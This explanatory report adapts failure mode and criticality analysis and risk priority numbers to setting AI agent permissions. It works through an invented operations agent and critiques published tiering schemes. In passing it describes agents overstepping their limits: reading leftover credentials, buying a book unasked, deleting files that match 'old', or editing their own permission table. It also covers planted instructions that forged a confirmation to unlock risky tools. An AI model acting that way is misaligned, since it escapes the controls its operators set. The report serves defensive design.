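# Setting AI agent permissions by failure mode and criticality analysis

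## What is failure mode and criticality analysis, and what is an agent permission?

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an engineering method for listing the ways each part of a system can fail and how each failure affects the rest of the system. Each way of failing is called a failure mode, such as a valve sticking open or leaking. Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) also ranks the failures, so that engineers know which to deal with first. Engineers use both methods on aircraft, cars, spacecraft and hospital procedures.

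An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so that its output can send an email, change a file or move money as well as answer a question. Whoever runs the agent has to decide which of these actions it may take without asking anyone, and that decision is a permission. Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) suggests a systematic way to decide, which is to list how each action could go wrong, score the failures, and set the permission according to the scores.

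### Where the method came from

The US military issued its first FMECA procedure in 1949, but Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, found that authors disagree about the year the method was invented and who invented it. Some credit Ford with creating it in 1977, although Ford and Toyota were both using it before then. *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), a guide the Reliability Analysis Center wrote under a US Air Force contract, credits NASA, which did use the method early, on the Apollo programme.

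The classic version is the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), which engineers call MIL-STD-1629A. The Department withdrew it in August 1998 without a replacement, but the method is still used. The NASA Goddard Space Flight Center's *GSFC-HDBK-8004* (2024) is a handbook on failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) for the centre's missions, and hospital physicists now routinely use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to check radiotherapy.

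### The worksheet

The analysis itself is a table with one row for each failure mode. A good example comes from Lis, Newhauser and colleagues (2021), in *A Modular System for Treating Moving Anatomical Targets With Scanned Ion Beams*, who analysed a machine that aims a beam of ions at a tumour while the patient breathes. They found 58 potential errors. One of them, laid out in the usual columns, looks like this:

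| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Scanning magnet |
| Function | Steers the beam across one slice of the tumour |
| Failure mode | Drifts gradually while the beam is on |
| Cause | Faulty position feedback from the beam monitors |
| Local effect | The beam lands a few millimetres off |
| System effect | Limited toxicity or overdose for the patient |
| Existing control | Two position monitors, automatic interlocks, a daily test |

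The 1980 worksheet has a few more columns, including the mission phase and the effect one level up from the failed part. The Department of Defense also gave analysts a checklist to apply to every output, so that they would not list only the failures that came easily to mind. The checklist covers operating too early, failing to operate when needed, operating intermittently, failing to stop, losing output, and delivering degraded output. Most of these apply directly to software that acts. For example, an email can go out too early, and a clean-up job can fail to stop.

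Two ground rules apply to the whole table. Analysts judge severity by the worst consequence a failure could have. They also treat each failure as the only one in the system, but if nobody would notice it, they also consider what would happen if a second failure occurred.

The 1980 standard explicitly excludes software, but its rows need not be physical parts. It allows a "functional" analysis, which starts from what a system is supposed to do. The UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA* guidance suggests reviewing an operation with columns for the operation, the deviation, the consequence, and the correcting or reversing action. An agent's tool call is an operation in this sense, and the last column matters a great deal for it, since the main difference between saving a draft and sending it is that only saving can be undone. There are also precedents closer to AI. *Towards quality management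 of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (2024) proposes the radiotherapy version of FMEA for medical AI systems, though not for agents, and *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* (2025) extends the severity score to cover damage to data as well as to patients.

### Ranking by three scores

The commonest ranking today uses three scores, each from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. Severity is how bad the failure is. Occurrence is how often it happens. Detection is how hard it is to catch before it does harm, so a high detection score means that the failure is likely to slip through (newcomers often read this one backwards). A scale needs anchors, meaning short descriptions of what each number stands for. These are some of the ones that Lis and colleagues used:

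| Score | Severity | Occurrence: one failure every | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No effect on care | 4 years or more | Impossible to miss |
| 4 | Minor error in the dose | 6 months | Easy to detect |
| 6 | Some toxicity, or a somewhat excessive dose | fortnight | Rather hard to notice |
| 7 | Wrong dose that could be serious | week | Rather hard to notice |
| 9 | Very serious wrong dose | day | Nearly undetectable |
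| 10 | Death of the patient | hour | Undetectable |

The risk priority number (RPN) is the product of the severity, occurrence and detection scores, and ranges from 1 to 1,000. For the drifting magnet, Lis and colleagues chose a severity of 6, an occurrence of 10 (without position feedback, the drift could happen at every delivery) and a detection score of 7. The RPN is 6 × 10 × 7 = 420.

Other industries write their own anchors, so the same score can mean different things. In Quality-One's *Severity, Occurrence, and Detection Criteria for Design FMEA* (2002), a consultancy's guide for car makers, a severity of 10 is a failure that makes the vehicle unsafe or illegal without warning, and a 2 is a squeak or poor finish that only discriminating customers notice. The guide defines an occurrence of 10 as at least 100 failures per thousand vehicles, while *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care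 Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* defines it as more than one failure in an eight-hour nursing shift. An RPN therefore means little without its anchors, and a 200 from one industry can't be compared with a 200 from another.

Some detection scales measure only whether anyone would notice a failure. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* (2026), by contrast, reserves a score of 1 for machinery that both detects the failure and stops it automatically before anyone is in danger. A 7 describes a failure that often comes to light only after a near miss (a failure that somebody caught, or that happened to do no harm) or once the danger has arisen. On a scale like this, even a perfect record of an agent's actions scores poorly if people don't read it until the next morning.

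Scores also depend on whether the analyst counts the safeguards. Lis and colleagues scored every failure as if no safety check existed, which gives an inherent score. A residual score takes the safeguards into account. Quality-One's sample worksheet shows how a residual score changes when a precaution is added. Its failure mode is a badly performed FMEA, with a severity of 10, an occurrence of 5 and a detection score of 2, for an RPN of 100. After the company brings in an expert facilitator, a service Quality-One sells, occurrence falls to 2 and the RPN to 40. Severity stays at 10, which Quality-One tells users to expect because precautions usually make a failure rarer or easier to catch without making it less severe.

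There is no agreed RPN above which a team must act. Quality-One rejects thresholds and tells teams to work on the top 20% of the list, along with any failure whose severity is high enough. Lis and colleagues treated a failure as high risk if its RPN was above 125 or its severity was above 5. Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026), in *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, describe the RPN as still the dominant ranking in radiotherapy, even though car industry associations introduced an alternative in 2019 because of the RPN's known faults.

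### Ranking by failure rates

MIL-STD-1629A does not use the RPN. Analysts first sort each failure mode into one of four severity categories: catastrophic (death or loss of the whole system), critical, marginal and minor. Within a category, they then calculate a criticality number:

Cm = β × α × λ × t

- λ (lambda) is the part's failure rate, usually in failures per hour.
- α (alpha) is the fraction of the part's failures that take this particular form. The Reliability Analysis Center gives the example of a common type of transistor: 57% of its failures are excessive leakage, 34% are a low breakdown voltage and 9% are an open circuit. The fractions for a part add up to 1.
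- β (beta) is the probability that the failure, once it has happened, really does lead to a loss of the given severity.
- t is the time for which the part operates, in hours (or the number of operating cycles).

A part that fails twice in a million hours has a failure rate, λ, of 0.000002 per hour. If 30% of its failures are of the mode being analyzed, half of those end in the loss of the mission, and the mission lasts 1,000 hours, then Cm = 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.000002 × 1,000 = 0.0003, or about three lost missions in every ten thousand. If a second failure mode of the same part, in the same severity category, has a criticality number of 0.0002, the analyst can add the two to get 0.0005 for the part as a whole.

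So the criticality number is an expected count, unlike an RPN of 420. It also leaves severity out of the multiplication. The analyst instead plots the criticality number against the severity category on a grid, so a reader can see whether a failure ranks high because it is frequent or because it is severe.

The two measures also differ in their inputs. The criticality number starts from failure rates measured in tests or in service, whereas the three scores behind an RPN are usually judgements. In the ion-beam study, a group of experts reached them by consensus. But the criticality number involves judgement too. The Department of Defense describes β as the analyst's judgement, and lets analysts estimate α as well when they have no data. It warns that the resulting numbers rest on "subjective judgments" and are useful only for setting relative priorities.

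When no failure rates are available, the 1980 standard uses five levels of probability, from "frequent" to "extremely unlikely", and defines each as a share of the item's overall probability of failure. The Reliability Analysis Center pointed out that this cannot work as written, because an analyst without failure rates does not know the overall probability either. It advised treating the levels as a reference and adapting them by judgement.

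### What an agent does when it acts

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn one into an agent, a developer writes a program around it and gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. When the model's output contains a request in the right format (run this search, send this message to this address), the program carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. The cycle repeats until the task is over.

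In this report, an action is one such tool call together with its arguments, the credential it uses and the environment it runs in. You can't judge an action's risk from the tool's name alone, because a tool with the same name may delete a table in a test copy of a database, which is routine, or in the live database, which could be catastrophic.

A credential is a secret, such as a password, a key or a temporary token, that a service checks to determine who is making a request and what they may do. A credential can be limited to reading but not writing, cover a single folder, or expire in an hour. Usually the surrounding program holds the credential and attaches it to the request, so the model doesn't need access to it. But an agent that can run arbitrary commands on a computer can often read credentials that people have left in files there, which can let it do more than its list of tools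 suggests.

### Where a permission takes effect

There are three places to enforce a permission, and they differ a lot in strength.

The weakest way to set a permission is in the prompt, the written instructions that the model receives. An operator can write "never delete anything without asking", and the model will usually comply, but nothing checks that it does. The model may still make the forbidden call if the task is ambiguous or if a web page it reads contains hidden hostile instructions.

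Permissions can be enforced more reliably in the software around the model. Before running a tool call, this software can check it against a list of rules, then block it or pause until a person approves. This works whatever the model outputs, as long as every route to the outcome passes through the check. Often, at least one route does not. For example, blocking the "delete file" tool does not prevent deletion if the agent can also run a command that deletes the file.

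The third place is the service that receives the call, such as the database, bank or email provider. If the credential allows only reading, the service rejects any attempt to write, no matter which tool or program sent it. But an operator can choose only among the restrictions that the service's designers built, and a payment service might have no way to allow refunds of $5 while refusing refunds of $5,000. The protection also fails if the agent gets a more powerful credential.

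With these pieces in place, four permission tiers cover most of what an operator might want:

- Automatic: the action runs, and nobody needs to look at it.
- Logged: the action runs, and a person reviews the record afterwards.
- Approval: a person agrees before the action runs.
- Withheld: the agent has no credential for the action.

A prompt cannot enforce the approval tier, because the operator would be relying only on the model to comply. Approval requires a check in the surrounding software or in the service. The service itself must enforce withholding, because the action has to fail even if the agent attempts it. Logging requires a record that the agent cannot edit, and it makes sense only when dealing with the harm can wait until somebody reads the record.

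### Why rank actions by consequence?

The question is whether we can use severity, occurrence and detection scores to decide which actions an AI agent may take alone, which need a person's approval and which it should be unable to take.

Ranking an agent's actions by consequence is appealing mainly because there are too many to review individually. An agent with 40 tools, three environments and two credentials has up to 240 combinations, even before counting the different arguments each tool can take. Nobody can consider all of them carefully every time the agent runs. People who face hundreds of approval requests a day stop reading them, so requiring approval for everything is safe only in theory. Making everything automatic works for most calls, but one in ten thousand might empty an account. A ranking would let the operator reserve human review for the few actions where a mistake would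 do serious harm. This was the original purpose of FMECA. The Department of Defense gives its first purpose as identifying catastrophic and critical failures early, while there is still time to design them out.

The method might suit permissions better than it suited hardware. The Department acknowledges in its foreword that the greatest criticism of FMECA was probably its "limited use in improving designs", because analysts tended to work in isolation and deliver their results too late. A factory can build an aircraft without using the finished worksheet, but a worksheet that sets an agent's permissions takes effect at the next tool call, along with any mistakes in its scores.

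## How would severity, occurrence and detection scores set a permission for each action?

The procedure has six steps. The operator lists the actions the agent can take, writes down how each could go wrong, scores those failures, turns the scores into permission tiers, enforces the tiers, and reviews them when something changes. The worked example is an invented operations agent at a small software firm. It answers staff questions from the company wiki, looks up customer records, sends emails, issues refunds, edits code, and manages the firm's servers and storage.

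### Listing the actions

The agent's list of tools is only a starting point, since one tool can perform many actions. Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, sorted the tool calls of a calendar, email and file assistant into four tiers. R0 calls only read, R1 calls make small reversible changes, R2 calls affect outsiders, money or privacy, and R3 calls are destructive or hard to reverse. A call's tier depends on its arguments as well as the tool, because a bulk delete is far more dangerous without a filter than with one. *AURA* (2025), a risk assessment framework for agents, likewise scores an action together with its context.

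Labelling each tool once is less work than scoring each action, but a single label has to cover uses with very different risks. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) had two annotators label tools as low, medium or high risk, according to whether the effect is reversible, whether outsiders see it and whether it moves anything of value. A tool for updating calendar events was hard to label because it is usually harmless but could move a legal deadline. When the annotators disagreed, the tool got the higher label. This is the safer choice, but it puts the same restrictions on rescheduling a lunch as on rescheduling a court date.

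Scoring a whole agent is even cruder. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives each tool a weight, from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5.0 for irreversible writes such as wire transfers. It warns against simply adding up the weights, because a read-only indexer with dozens of endpoints could end up in the top risk tier.

A capability such as "file and data management" is too coarse a unit for a permission, since it covers both reading a spreadsheet and deleting a database. Analysing capabilities does make sense for a central team overseeing hundreds of systems. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents a framework for this from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. The framework analyses capabilities instead of tools because tools are numerous and change quickly, so controls written for each one soon go out of date.

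The operator can't list every possible argument, so it has to group the arguments. Deleting up to 20 records that match a filter could be one action, and deleting more than 20 could be another. The software around the model must be able to tell the groups apart when the call arrives. It can count the matching records or check whether a server belongs to staging (the test copy of the system) or production (the live one), but it can't check whether a record is unimportant.

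### Writing the failure modes

Each action then gets a row for each way it could go wrong. An agent deleting a storage volume (a virtual disk) could delete the wrong one, or delete the right one before anybody has copied its data. The Department of Defense's 1980 checklist is good for identifying the second kind of mistake because it includes operating too early and failing to stop.

It is less good at prompting analysts to consider actions that nobody asked the agent to take. *AI Guidance, Augmentation, Tolerance, and Enforcement (AIGATE) Analysis Process* (Roseberry, 2025) lists harms for this purpose, including spending money, exposing private data, reconfiguring a system and starting a process. Roseberry describes an AI testing tool that followed a link from the website under test to a shop and tried to buy a book. An analyst working only from the tool's intended function would probably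 have missed that. Misread instructions also need rows. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes active files because they match the word "old".

An action with several rows should get the strictest tier assigned to any of them. Averaging the rows would let a few trivial failures hide a serious one.

### Scoring them and choosing a tier

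The anchors have to suit agents, so radiotherapy anchors won't do. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) provides a severity scale for what an agent did when an attacker tried to misuse it. Creating a draft is level 2, irreversibly deleting a file is level 3, sending the attacker's message to an outside address is level 4, and sharing a file with another party is level 5. The top level, 6, is sending data out and then deleting the record of having sent it. The scale is for grading attacks, where leaks are the main concern. An operations team might well want to rank deletion higher, for example if the firm has only one copy of its customer database.

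The table below lists one failure mode for each of the operations agent's actions. Suppose the firm withholds any action with an RPN of 400 or more, requires approval for those scoring 150 to 399, logs those scoring 50 to 149, and lets anything lower run automatically. The scores and cut-offs are illustrative.

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
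| Repeats a stale wiki page | 3 | 9 | 8 | 216 | Approval |
| Reads records outside its task | 4 | 6 | 8 | 192 | Approval |
| Emails a customer wrongly | 5 | 5 | 6 | 150 | Approval |
| Edits code wrongly on a branch | 3 | 8 | 3 | 72 | Logged |
| Refunds the wrong customer | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 | Logged |
| Deletes a production credential | 8 | 2 | 4 | 64 | Logged |
| Deletes the wrong storage volume | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 | Logged |
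| Restarts the wrong staging service | 2 | 6 | 2 | 24 | Automatic |

Each score looks reasonable on its own. The stale wiki page gets a 3 for severity because somebody wastes an afternoon on old instructions, a 9 for occurrence because company wikis are full of old pages, and an 8 for detection because a stale answer reads just as well as a correct one. Deleting the wrong volume gets a 10 for severity because so much depends on the disk, but it gets low scores for occurrence and detection because it should happen rarely and the firm's monitoring would raise an alarm within a minute.

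The tiers are a poor fit for these actions. A person must approve every wiki search, while the agent can delete a storage volume on its own and someone reads about it later. Approval wouldn't help much with the wiki searches, because the approver would see the search terms but not the age of the page returned, and so would have no reason to object. Searching the wiki is also probably the agent's most frequent action, so staff would soon stop reading the requests.

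Moving the cut-offs doesn't help. To bring volume deletion into the approval tier, the firm would have to lower that cut-off from 150 to 60, and then seven of the eight actions would need approval. Any cut-off low enough to withhold volume deletion would also withhold the wiki search. Using a published threshold doesn't help either. AWS's *Implementation guidelines*, which Amazon's cloud business wrote for teams analysing cloud systems, advise starting with failure modes whose RPN is above 200, which on this list means starting with the wiki search.

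### Detection before the harm or after it?

The problem comes partly from how the firm defined detection. The analyst gave volume deletion a 3 because an alarm goes off within a minute. That score fits the definition used by Relyence, a reliability software company, whose *FMEA Risk Assessment White Paper* (2020) defines detection as how easy or difficult it is to identify the problem. HBK's *Examining Risk Priority Numbers in FMEA* defines it more strictly, as the likelihood of detecting the cause of a failure before it reaches the end user.

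In a factory, the two definitions often give similar scores, because an inspector who spots a cracked part can pull it off the line before a customer gets it. An agent's tool call leaves no time to intervene, so the alarm sounds only after the volume has been deleted. On the stricter definition, detection is a 9, the RPN is 10 × 2 × 9 = 180, and volume deletion moves into the approval tier.

The stricter definition is right for permissions because a permission is a decision about what happens before the action runs. It also gives sensible scores when circumstances change. If the storage provider keeps deleted volumes for a week, an alarm after one minute comes before the permanent loss, so a detection score of 3 is fair.

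Raising the detection score doesn't fix the whole table. Deleting a production credential takes a live service down at once, so its detection score should also rise to 9. That gives 8 × 2 × 9 = 144, which is still in the logged tier, and the wiki search still ranks above both deletions. The remaining error comes from multiplying the scores.

### Scores before safeguards and after them

The procedure has a circularity that the operator has to break. Approval is itself a way of detecting failures before they do harm. Suppose the firm puts volume deletion in the approval tier because it scores 180. A person now reads each request and catches most of the mistakes, so at the next review the analyst lowers the detection score from 9 to 3. The RPN falls to 60, which puts the action in the logged tier. The firm removes the approval step, and the true score returns to 180.

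Withholding a credential has the same problem in a more extreme form. An agent with no credential for an action almost never gets that action wrong, so the occurrence score drops to 1, and someone reading the table naively would conclude that the credential is safe to give back.

Setting tiers on inherent scores avoids this problem. The analyst has to leave out at least approval and log review, because the tiers themselves supply those. Safeguards that stay in place whatever the tier, such as the week's grace on deleted volumes, are harder to classify. Ignoring the grace period would make the agent's permissions stricter than they need to be, but if the score counts it and somebody later turns it off to save money, the score will be wrong and nothing in the table will show it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) offers a reasonable compromise for security agents, which may disconnect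 a production machine without a person's approval only if automatic restoration exists and somebody has tested it.

Residual scores can still be used to check whether the chosen tier is strict enough. If the volumes have long, nearly identical names, a tired approver may not notice that the request names the wrong one. The detection score might then improve only from 9 to 7, leaving a residual RPN of 140, and the firm should consider withholding the action. Khoo and colleagues likewise add measures when the residual risk is unacceptable. A low residual score is a reason to keep the safeguard.

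### Enforcing the tiers and reviewing them

The table takes effect only when the operator turns each row into a check in the surrounding software or a limit on a credential. For example, the agent's code credential can allow writing to branches but not to the main copy. When an action needs approval, the software has to show the approver the exact arguments, such as which volume is involved, what is attached to it, and which environment it is in.

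Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, advise specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's while restricting its authority like an untrusted service account's. The model's confidence shouldn't grant it any permissions. Younesi's system estimates how likely each call is to be wrong, but a low estimate never authorises the call, and the application can still require human confirmation.

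Ghanem adds two rules that are easy to leave out of a scoring table. Approvers should form their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, since otherwise they tend to adopt it. People, never the agent, should decide on changes to the limits, because an agent that can edit the permission table effectively has every permission in it.

Reviews are needed whenever the system changes, as well as on a schedule. Pan and colleagues want the operator to document any change of prompt, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects, because evidence about the old configuration may no longer hold. For example, a new field in the operations agent's refund tool could change what a wrong call does. AWS also tells teams to test their occurrence and detection scores by experiment or against past records.

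### How published schemes tier agent actions

Several published schemes are similar, though few use all three scores. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* weighs the stakes, the reversibility of an agent's actions and the agent's "affordances" (what its design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools). Gaius' *FMEA Framework*, the documentation for a software system that monitors and repairs itself, is the closest to the worked example.

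| Scheme | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Sets permissions? | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younesi (R0 to R3) | Yes | Separate estimate that a call is wrong | No | No, chooses which model handles a step | Yes, but the benefit of the tiers was inconclusive |
| Iyer and Babu (low, medium, high) | Yes | No | No | Yes, for each tool | Yes, on seven hosted models |
| Khoo and colleagues | Impact, 1 to 5 | Likelihood, 1 to 5 | No | No, selects controls | No, left to future work |
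| Partnership on AI | Stakes and reversibility | No | No | No, sets how much monitoring an agent needs | None reported |
| Pan and colleagues (AI-FMEA) | Not scored | Not scored | Lists warning signs, without scores | No, lists controls | None reported for agents |
| Roseberry (AIGATE) | Two levels | No | No | Partly, chooses between enforcement and prompting | None reported |
| Ghanem | Consequence and reversibility | No | Whether an independent check exists | Yes, for each action | No |
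| Gaius | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but for repairs to faults | None reported |

Iyer and Babu have the best experimental result. Their software hides a risky tool from the model until a trusted source has confirmed some fact, such as the recipient of an email. This stopped instructions that an attacker had planted in emails or files from triggering the hidden high-risk tools. The protection failed when the researchers let the planted text forge the confirmation. It also doesn't stop an agent from passing wrong arguments to a tool it is authorised to use, as happens when it deletes the wrong volume.

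Younesi tested a different question, when a small model on a local computer should hand a step to a stronger one, but the results show how hard it is to demonstrate that risk tiers help. Younesi compared the system with and without its risk information on 52 tasks, sending the same share of steps to the stronger model each time. The success rate was 82.7% in both cases. The system took wrong actions in the riskier tiers in 3.8% of cases with the risk information and 5.8% without it, a difference of one step. None of the tasks included R3 actions, so the test could not show whether the tiers help with the destructive actions that matter most.

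The schemes differ most over occurrence. Khoo and colleagues describe an agent that builds web apps and could delete database tables. They rate the impact 3 out of 5, because the apps only reach a staging environment, and the likelihood 4, because coding agents have done this before. The example company's threshold is 3 for each score, so the risk counts as relevant and the company has to add controls. Separate thresholds avoid multiplying the scores but have a similar weakness. A failure with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2 would miss the likelihood threshold and not count as relevant, although every system must still adopt the framework's baseline controls.

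Roseberry, at the other extreme, ignores occurrence on the principle that if an AI can do something, it eventually will. The analyst marks each harm as one that must not happen or one the firm would prefer to avoid. If only a prompt prevents a "must not" harm, the analyst tries to replace the prompt with enforcement by code or a supervising person. This would restrict volume deletion immediately, but it would also restrict many other actions if the analyst applies "must not" widely. The method has no intermediate levels of restriction.

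These schemes drop or change the detection score most often. Partnership on AI treats it as a result of the analysis. The higher the stakes and the harder an action is to reverse, the more real-time monitoring the agent needs. This avoids the circularity of using a good monitoring score to argue for less monitoring. Ghanem keeps something like a detection score but asks whether there is a check independent of the acting model, preferably one that follows fixed rules. A second copy of the same model doesn't count, because it is likely to miss the same errors.

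Other work also multiplies three scores but replaces detection with exposure. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) multiplies the probability of harm by its impact and by the range of assets or people that the action affects. It then combines the result with reversibility and the agent's authority to decide whether to proceed, warn, retry or escalate. The formula is schematic, with no numerical scale for any of the terms. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) uses a similar product to sort failures that monitoring has already flagged, and sends the worst to a person. This determines which failures people review first but doesn't change the agent's permissions.

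### The scheme that uses all three scores

Gaius seems to be the only published scheme that multiplies severity, occurrence and detection and uses the product to decide when an AI system needs a person's agreement. When something breaks, the software looks the fault up in a catalogue of 34 failure modes. Faults with an RPN of up to 100 get an automatic repair. From 101 to 200 an AI agent helps with the diagnosis, from 201 to 400 a user must approve the repair, and above 400 a person has to step in. (The project's pages disagree about the top of the scale: Gaius' *Health & Self-Healing* sends anything above 300 to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.)

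In the catalogue, a hardware error in a graphics processor happens to have the same scores as the volume deletion, with a severity of 10, an occurrence of 2 and a detection score of 3. Its RPN of 60 puts it in the automatic tier. Gaius scores the fault rather than the repair, so the severity of 10 doesn't mean that the automatic repair is dangerous. But a permission should depend on the risk of the repair. Restarting a process may be a harmless response to a severe fault, and an agent might try a dangerous fix for a trivial one.

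The designers apparently saw that the RPN alone was not enough, because they added overrides. A detection score of 8 or more always requires approval, so "semantic drift" needs it despite an RPN of only 192. According to Gaius' *Remediation Strategies*, any repair that modifies data or changes a configuration also needs approval, whatever its RPN. Under that rule, a person would have to approve the volume deletion.

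Gaius also updates its scores automatically, which reintroduces the circularity. After each repair, the software moves a score a fifth of the way towards the latest evidence. A quick, successful repair lowers the occurrence score, even though the fault may be just as common as before. "Output quality drift" starts with scores of 5, 6 and 7, for an RPN of 210, so a user has to approve the repair. If that repair works and occurrence falls from 6 to 5.7, the RPN drops to 199.5, and the next repair no longer needs the user's approval unless it changes data or configuration.

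## What is wrong with multiplying the three scores?

Even with the stricter detection scores, the operations agent's wiki search has an RPN of 216, while deleting the wrong storage volume has an RPN of only 180. The problem is that the three scores are ranks, so their product depends on the arbitrary numbers used to label them.

### Scores that only give an order

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, uses a classification of scales that comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens:

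| Scale | What the numbers tell you | Example | Arithmetic that makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Whether two things are the same | Kinds of fruit | None |
| Ordinal | Which comes first | School grades | None |
| Interval | How far apart they are | Temperature in Celsius | Adding and subtracting |
| Ratio | How many times larger one is | Weight | Multiplying and dividing as well |

Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, uses temperature to show why multiplication needs a true zero. An 80°F day is 20 degrees warmer than a 60°F day, but not a third hotter. Converting both temperatures to Celsius changes the ratio from 1.33 to 1.71, although the weather is the same.

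The three scores carry even less information than temperatures, because nobody has established that the step from 3 to 4 is as big as the step from 9 to 10. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) gives the example of a doctor rating a patient's improvement from 1 to 5. A 4 is better than a 2, but it doesn't mean twice the improvement. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (Braband, 2016) suggests relabelling the categories with letters. A team can agree that C is worse than B, but nobody can say what B × C means, and writing 2 × 3 instead adds no information.

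Since only the order of the scores counts, any relabelling that keeps the order expresses the same judgement. Suppose the firm relabels severity 10 as 20. Volume deletion is still the most severe failure on the list, but its RPN is 20 × 2 × 9 = 360, above the wiki search's 216. If the top label were 23, the RPN would be 414 and the firm would withhold the action. If the firm relabelled severity 9 as 8.1 and severity 10 as 8.2, the RPN would be 147.6 and the agent could delete volumes without approval. The same judgement about volume deletion can therefore lead to three different tiers.

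If one failure scores at least as high as another on all three scales, and higher on at least one, its product will be larger under any relabelling. The eight actions form 28 pairs, and this rule settles only seven of them (using the stricter detection scores for the two deletions). Volume deletion always ranks above credential deletion, but its position relative to the other six actions depends on the labels.

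### Bowles's four objections

The best-known critique of the RPN is *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005), in which the engineer J. Bowles calls the method "seriously flawed". Shebl and colleagues set out four of his objections with numbers.

The scale has large gaps, because only 120 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 can be an RPN. No multiple of 11 is possible, and the highest value below 1,000 is 900. Gaps alone do little harm to a ranking, which depends only on order, but they mislead anyone who reads an RPN as a fraction of the worst case. Wheeler points out that 360 sounds low on a scale of 1,000, yet 862 of the 1,000 possible combinations of scores have a lower RPN.

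Duplicates are more serious, because failures with the same score may have little in common. The values 60, 72 and 120 can each arise from 24 different combinations. In the original eight-action table, refunding the wrong customer (4 × 4 × 4) and deleting a production credential (8 × 2 × 4) both scored 64. Using the car industry's anchors, Wheeler found a starker pair, both with an RPN of 360. One fault makes the car unsafe without warning, affects about one vehicle in three, and has a moderately high chance of being caught at the design stage. The other is a flaw in fit and finish that affects as many vehicles and can't be caught at that stage. A shorter scale still produces duplicates. One of Wheeler's clients used only the scores 1, 3, 6 and 9, which give 64 combinations but only 16 distinct values.

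The same small change in a score can also change the RPN by very different amounts. A failure with scores of 3, 8 and 8 (severity, occurrence, detection) has an RPN of 192, and so does one with 8, 3 and 8. One extra point of severity raises the first to 256 but the second only to 216. Each point of severity adds the product of the other two scores, so severity affects the RPN least when a failure is rare and easy to catch. One more point of severity would add 72 to the RPN of the wiki search, while raising the severity of volume deletion from 9 to 10 adds only 18. This is a problem for setting permissions, where rare and severe failures are the main worry.

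Bowles's remaining objection is that nobody states how much a point of severity is worth in points of occurrence or detection. A team would need to know this to compare two RPNs, and could work it out by, for example, putting costs on the scores. Multiplying the scores sets a trade-off anyway, because halving the detection score exactly cancels a doubling of the severity score. Krisper asks why a hazard should count as less severe just because we can detect it. This complaint is fair when detection means an alarm after the event, but less so when it means stopping the harm.

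Carnegie Mellon University's *Risk Priority Number* (2014), a set of slides on software defects in weapon systems, lets the analyst choose the numbers attached to each rating and add weights for what matters most. The analyst then at least chooses deliberately how the scores trade off against each other. A weight has to be an exponent to affect the ranking, because multiplying every severity score by 3 triples every RPN and leaves the order unchanged.

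Wheeler concludes that RPNs are nonsense and that teams should keep the three ratings but drop the product. "Nonsense" is slightly too strong, since the product always orders the seven clear-cut pairs correctly. But a team could order those pairs from the ratings alone, and the product is not a reliable guide to the other 21.

### Would another formula fix it?

Several researchers have tried to fix the RPN by combining the same scores differently. *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) tests four of these formulas on the heating and air conditioning of a train. Three reliability experts scored ten failure modes, and the paper ranks the failure modes by each formula.

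| Formula | Distinct values | Most combinations sharing one value | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| S × O × D | 120 | 24 | Gaps, duplicates and uneven sensitivity |
| S + O + D | 28 | 75 | Many more ties |
| 3^S + 3^O + 3^D | 220 | 6 | One high score swamps the other two |
| O × D × e^S | About 420 | 4 | Severity dominates |
| log(S × O × D) | 120 | 24 | Same order as the RPN, on a compressed scale |

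Adding the scores can give any whole number from 3 to 30, and a one-point increase in any score always raises the total by one, but three of the ten train failures tied at 21. The exponential formulas separate failures well but spread them over a very wide range, which makes it hard to choose a threshold. All five formulas ranked an electrical failure of the evaporator blower highest, but their rankings differed for much of the rest.

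Ciani and colleagues concluded that the ordinary RPN gave the most reasonable order. This is the best defence of the formula, but it is a judgement based on comparing the rankings with each other, not with a record of which failures turned out to matter on trains. On the operations agent's table, adding the scores instead of multiplying them puts volume deletion first with 21 and the wiki search second with 20. As long as the scores are only ranks, there is no reason to consider either formula more correct.

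Schemes that add up weights have a similar difficulty. *Recursive Governance* caps how much an agent's tools can add to its risk score, so that a long list of harmless tools can't dominate the score. But somebody still has to justify giving an irreversible write ten times the weight of reading internal data.

### The same problems in risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and consequence along the other, and a colour or score in each cell. Critics have written more about these grids than about the RPN, and much of their criticism applies to both.

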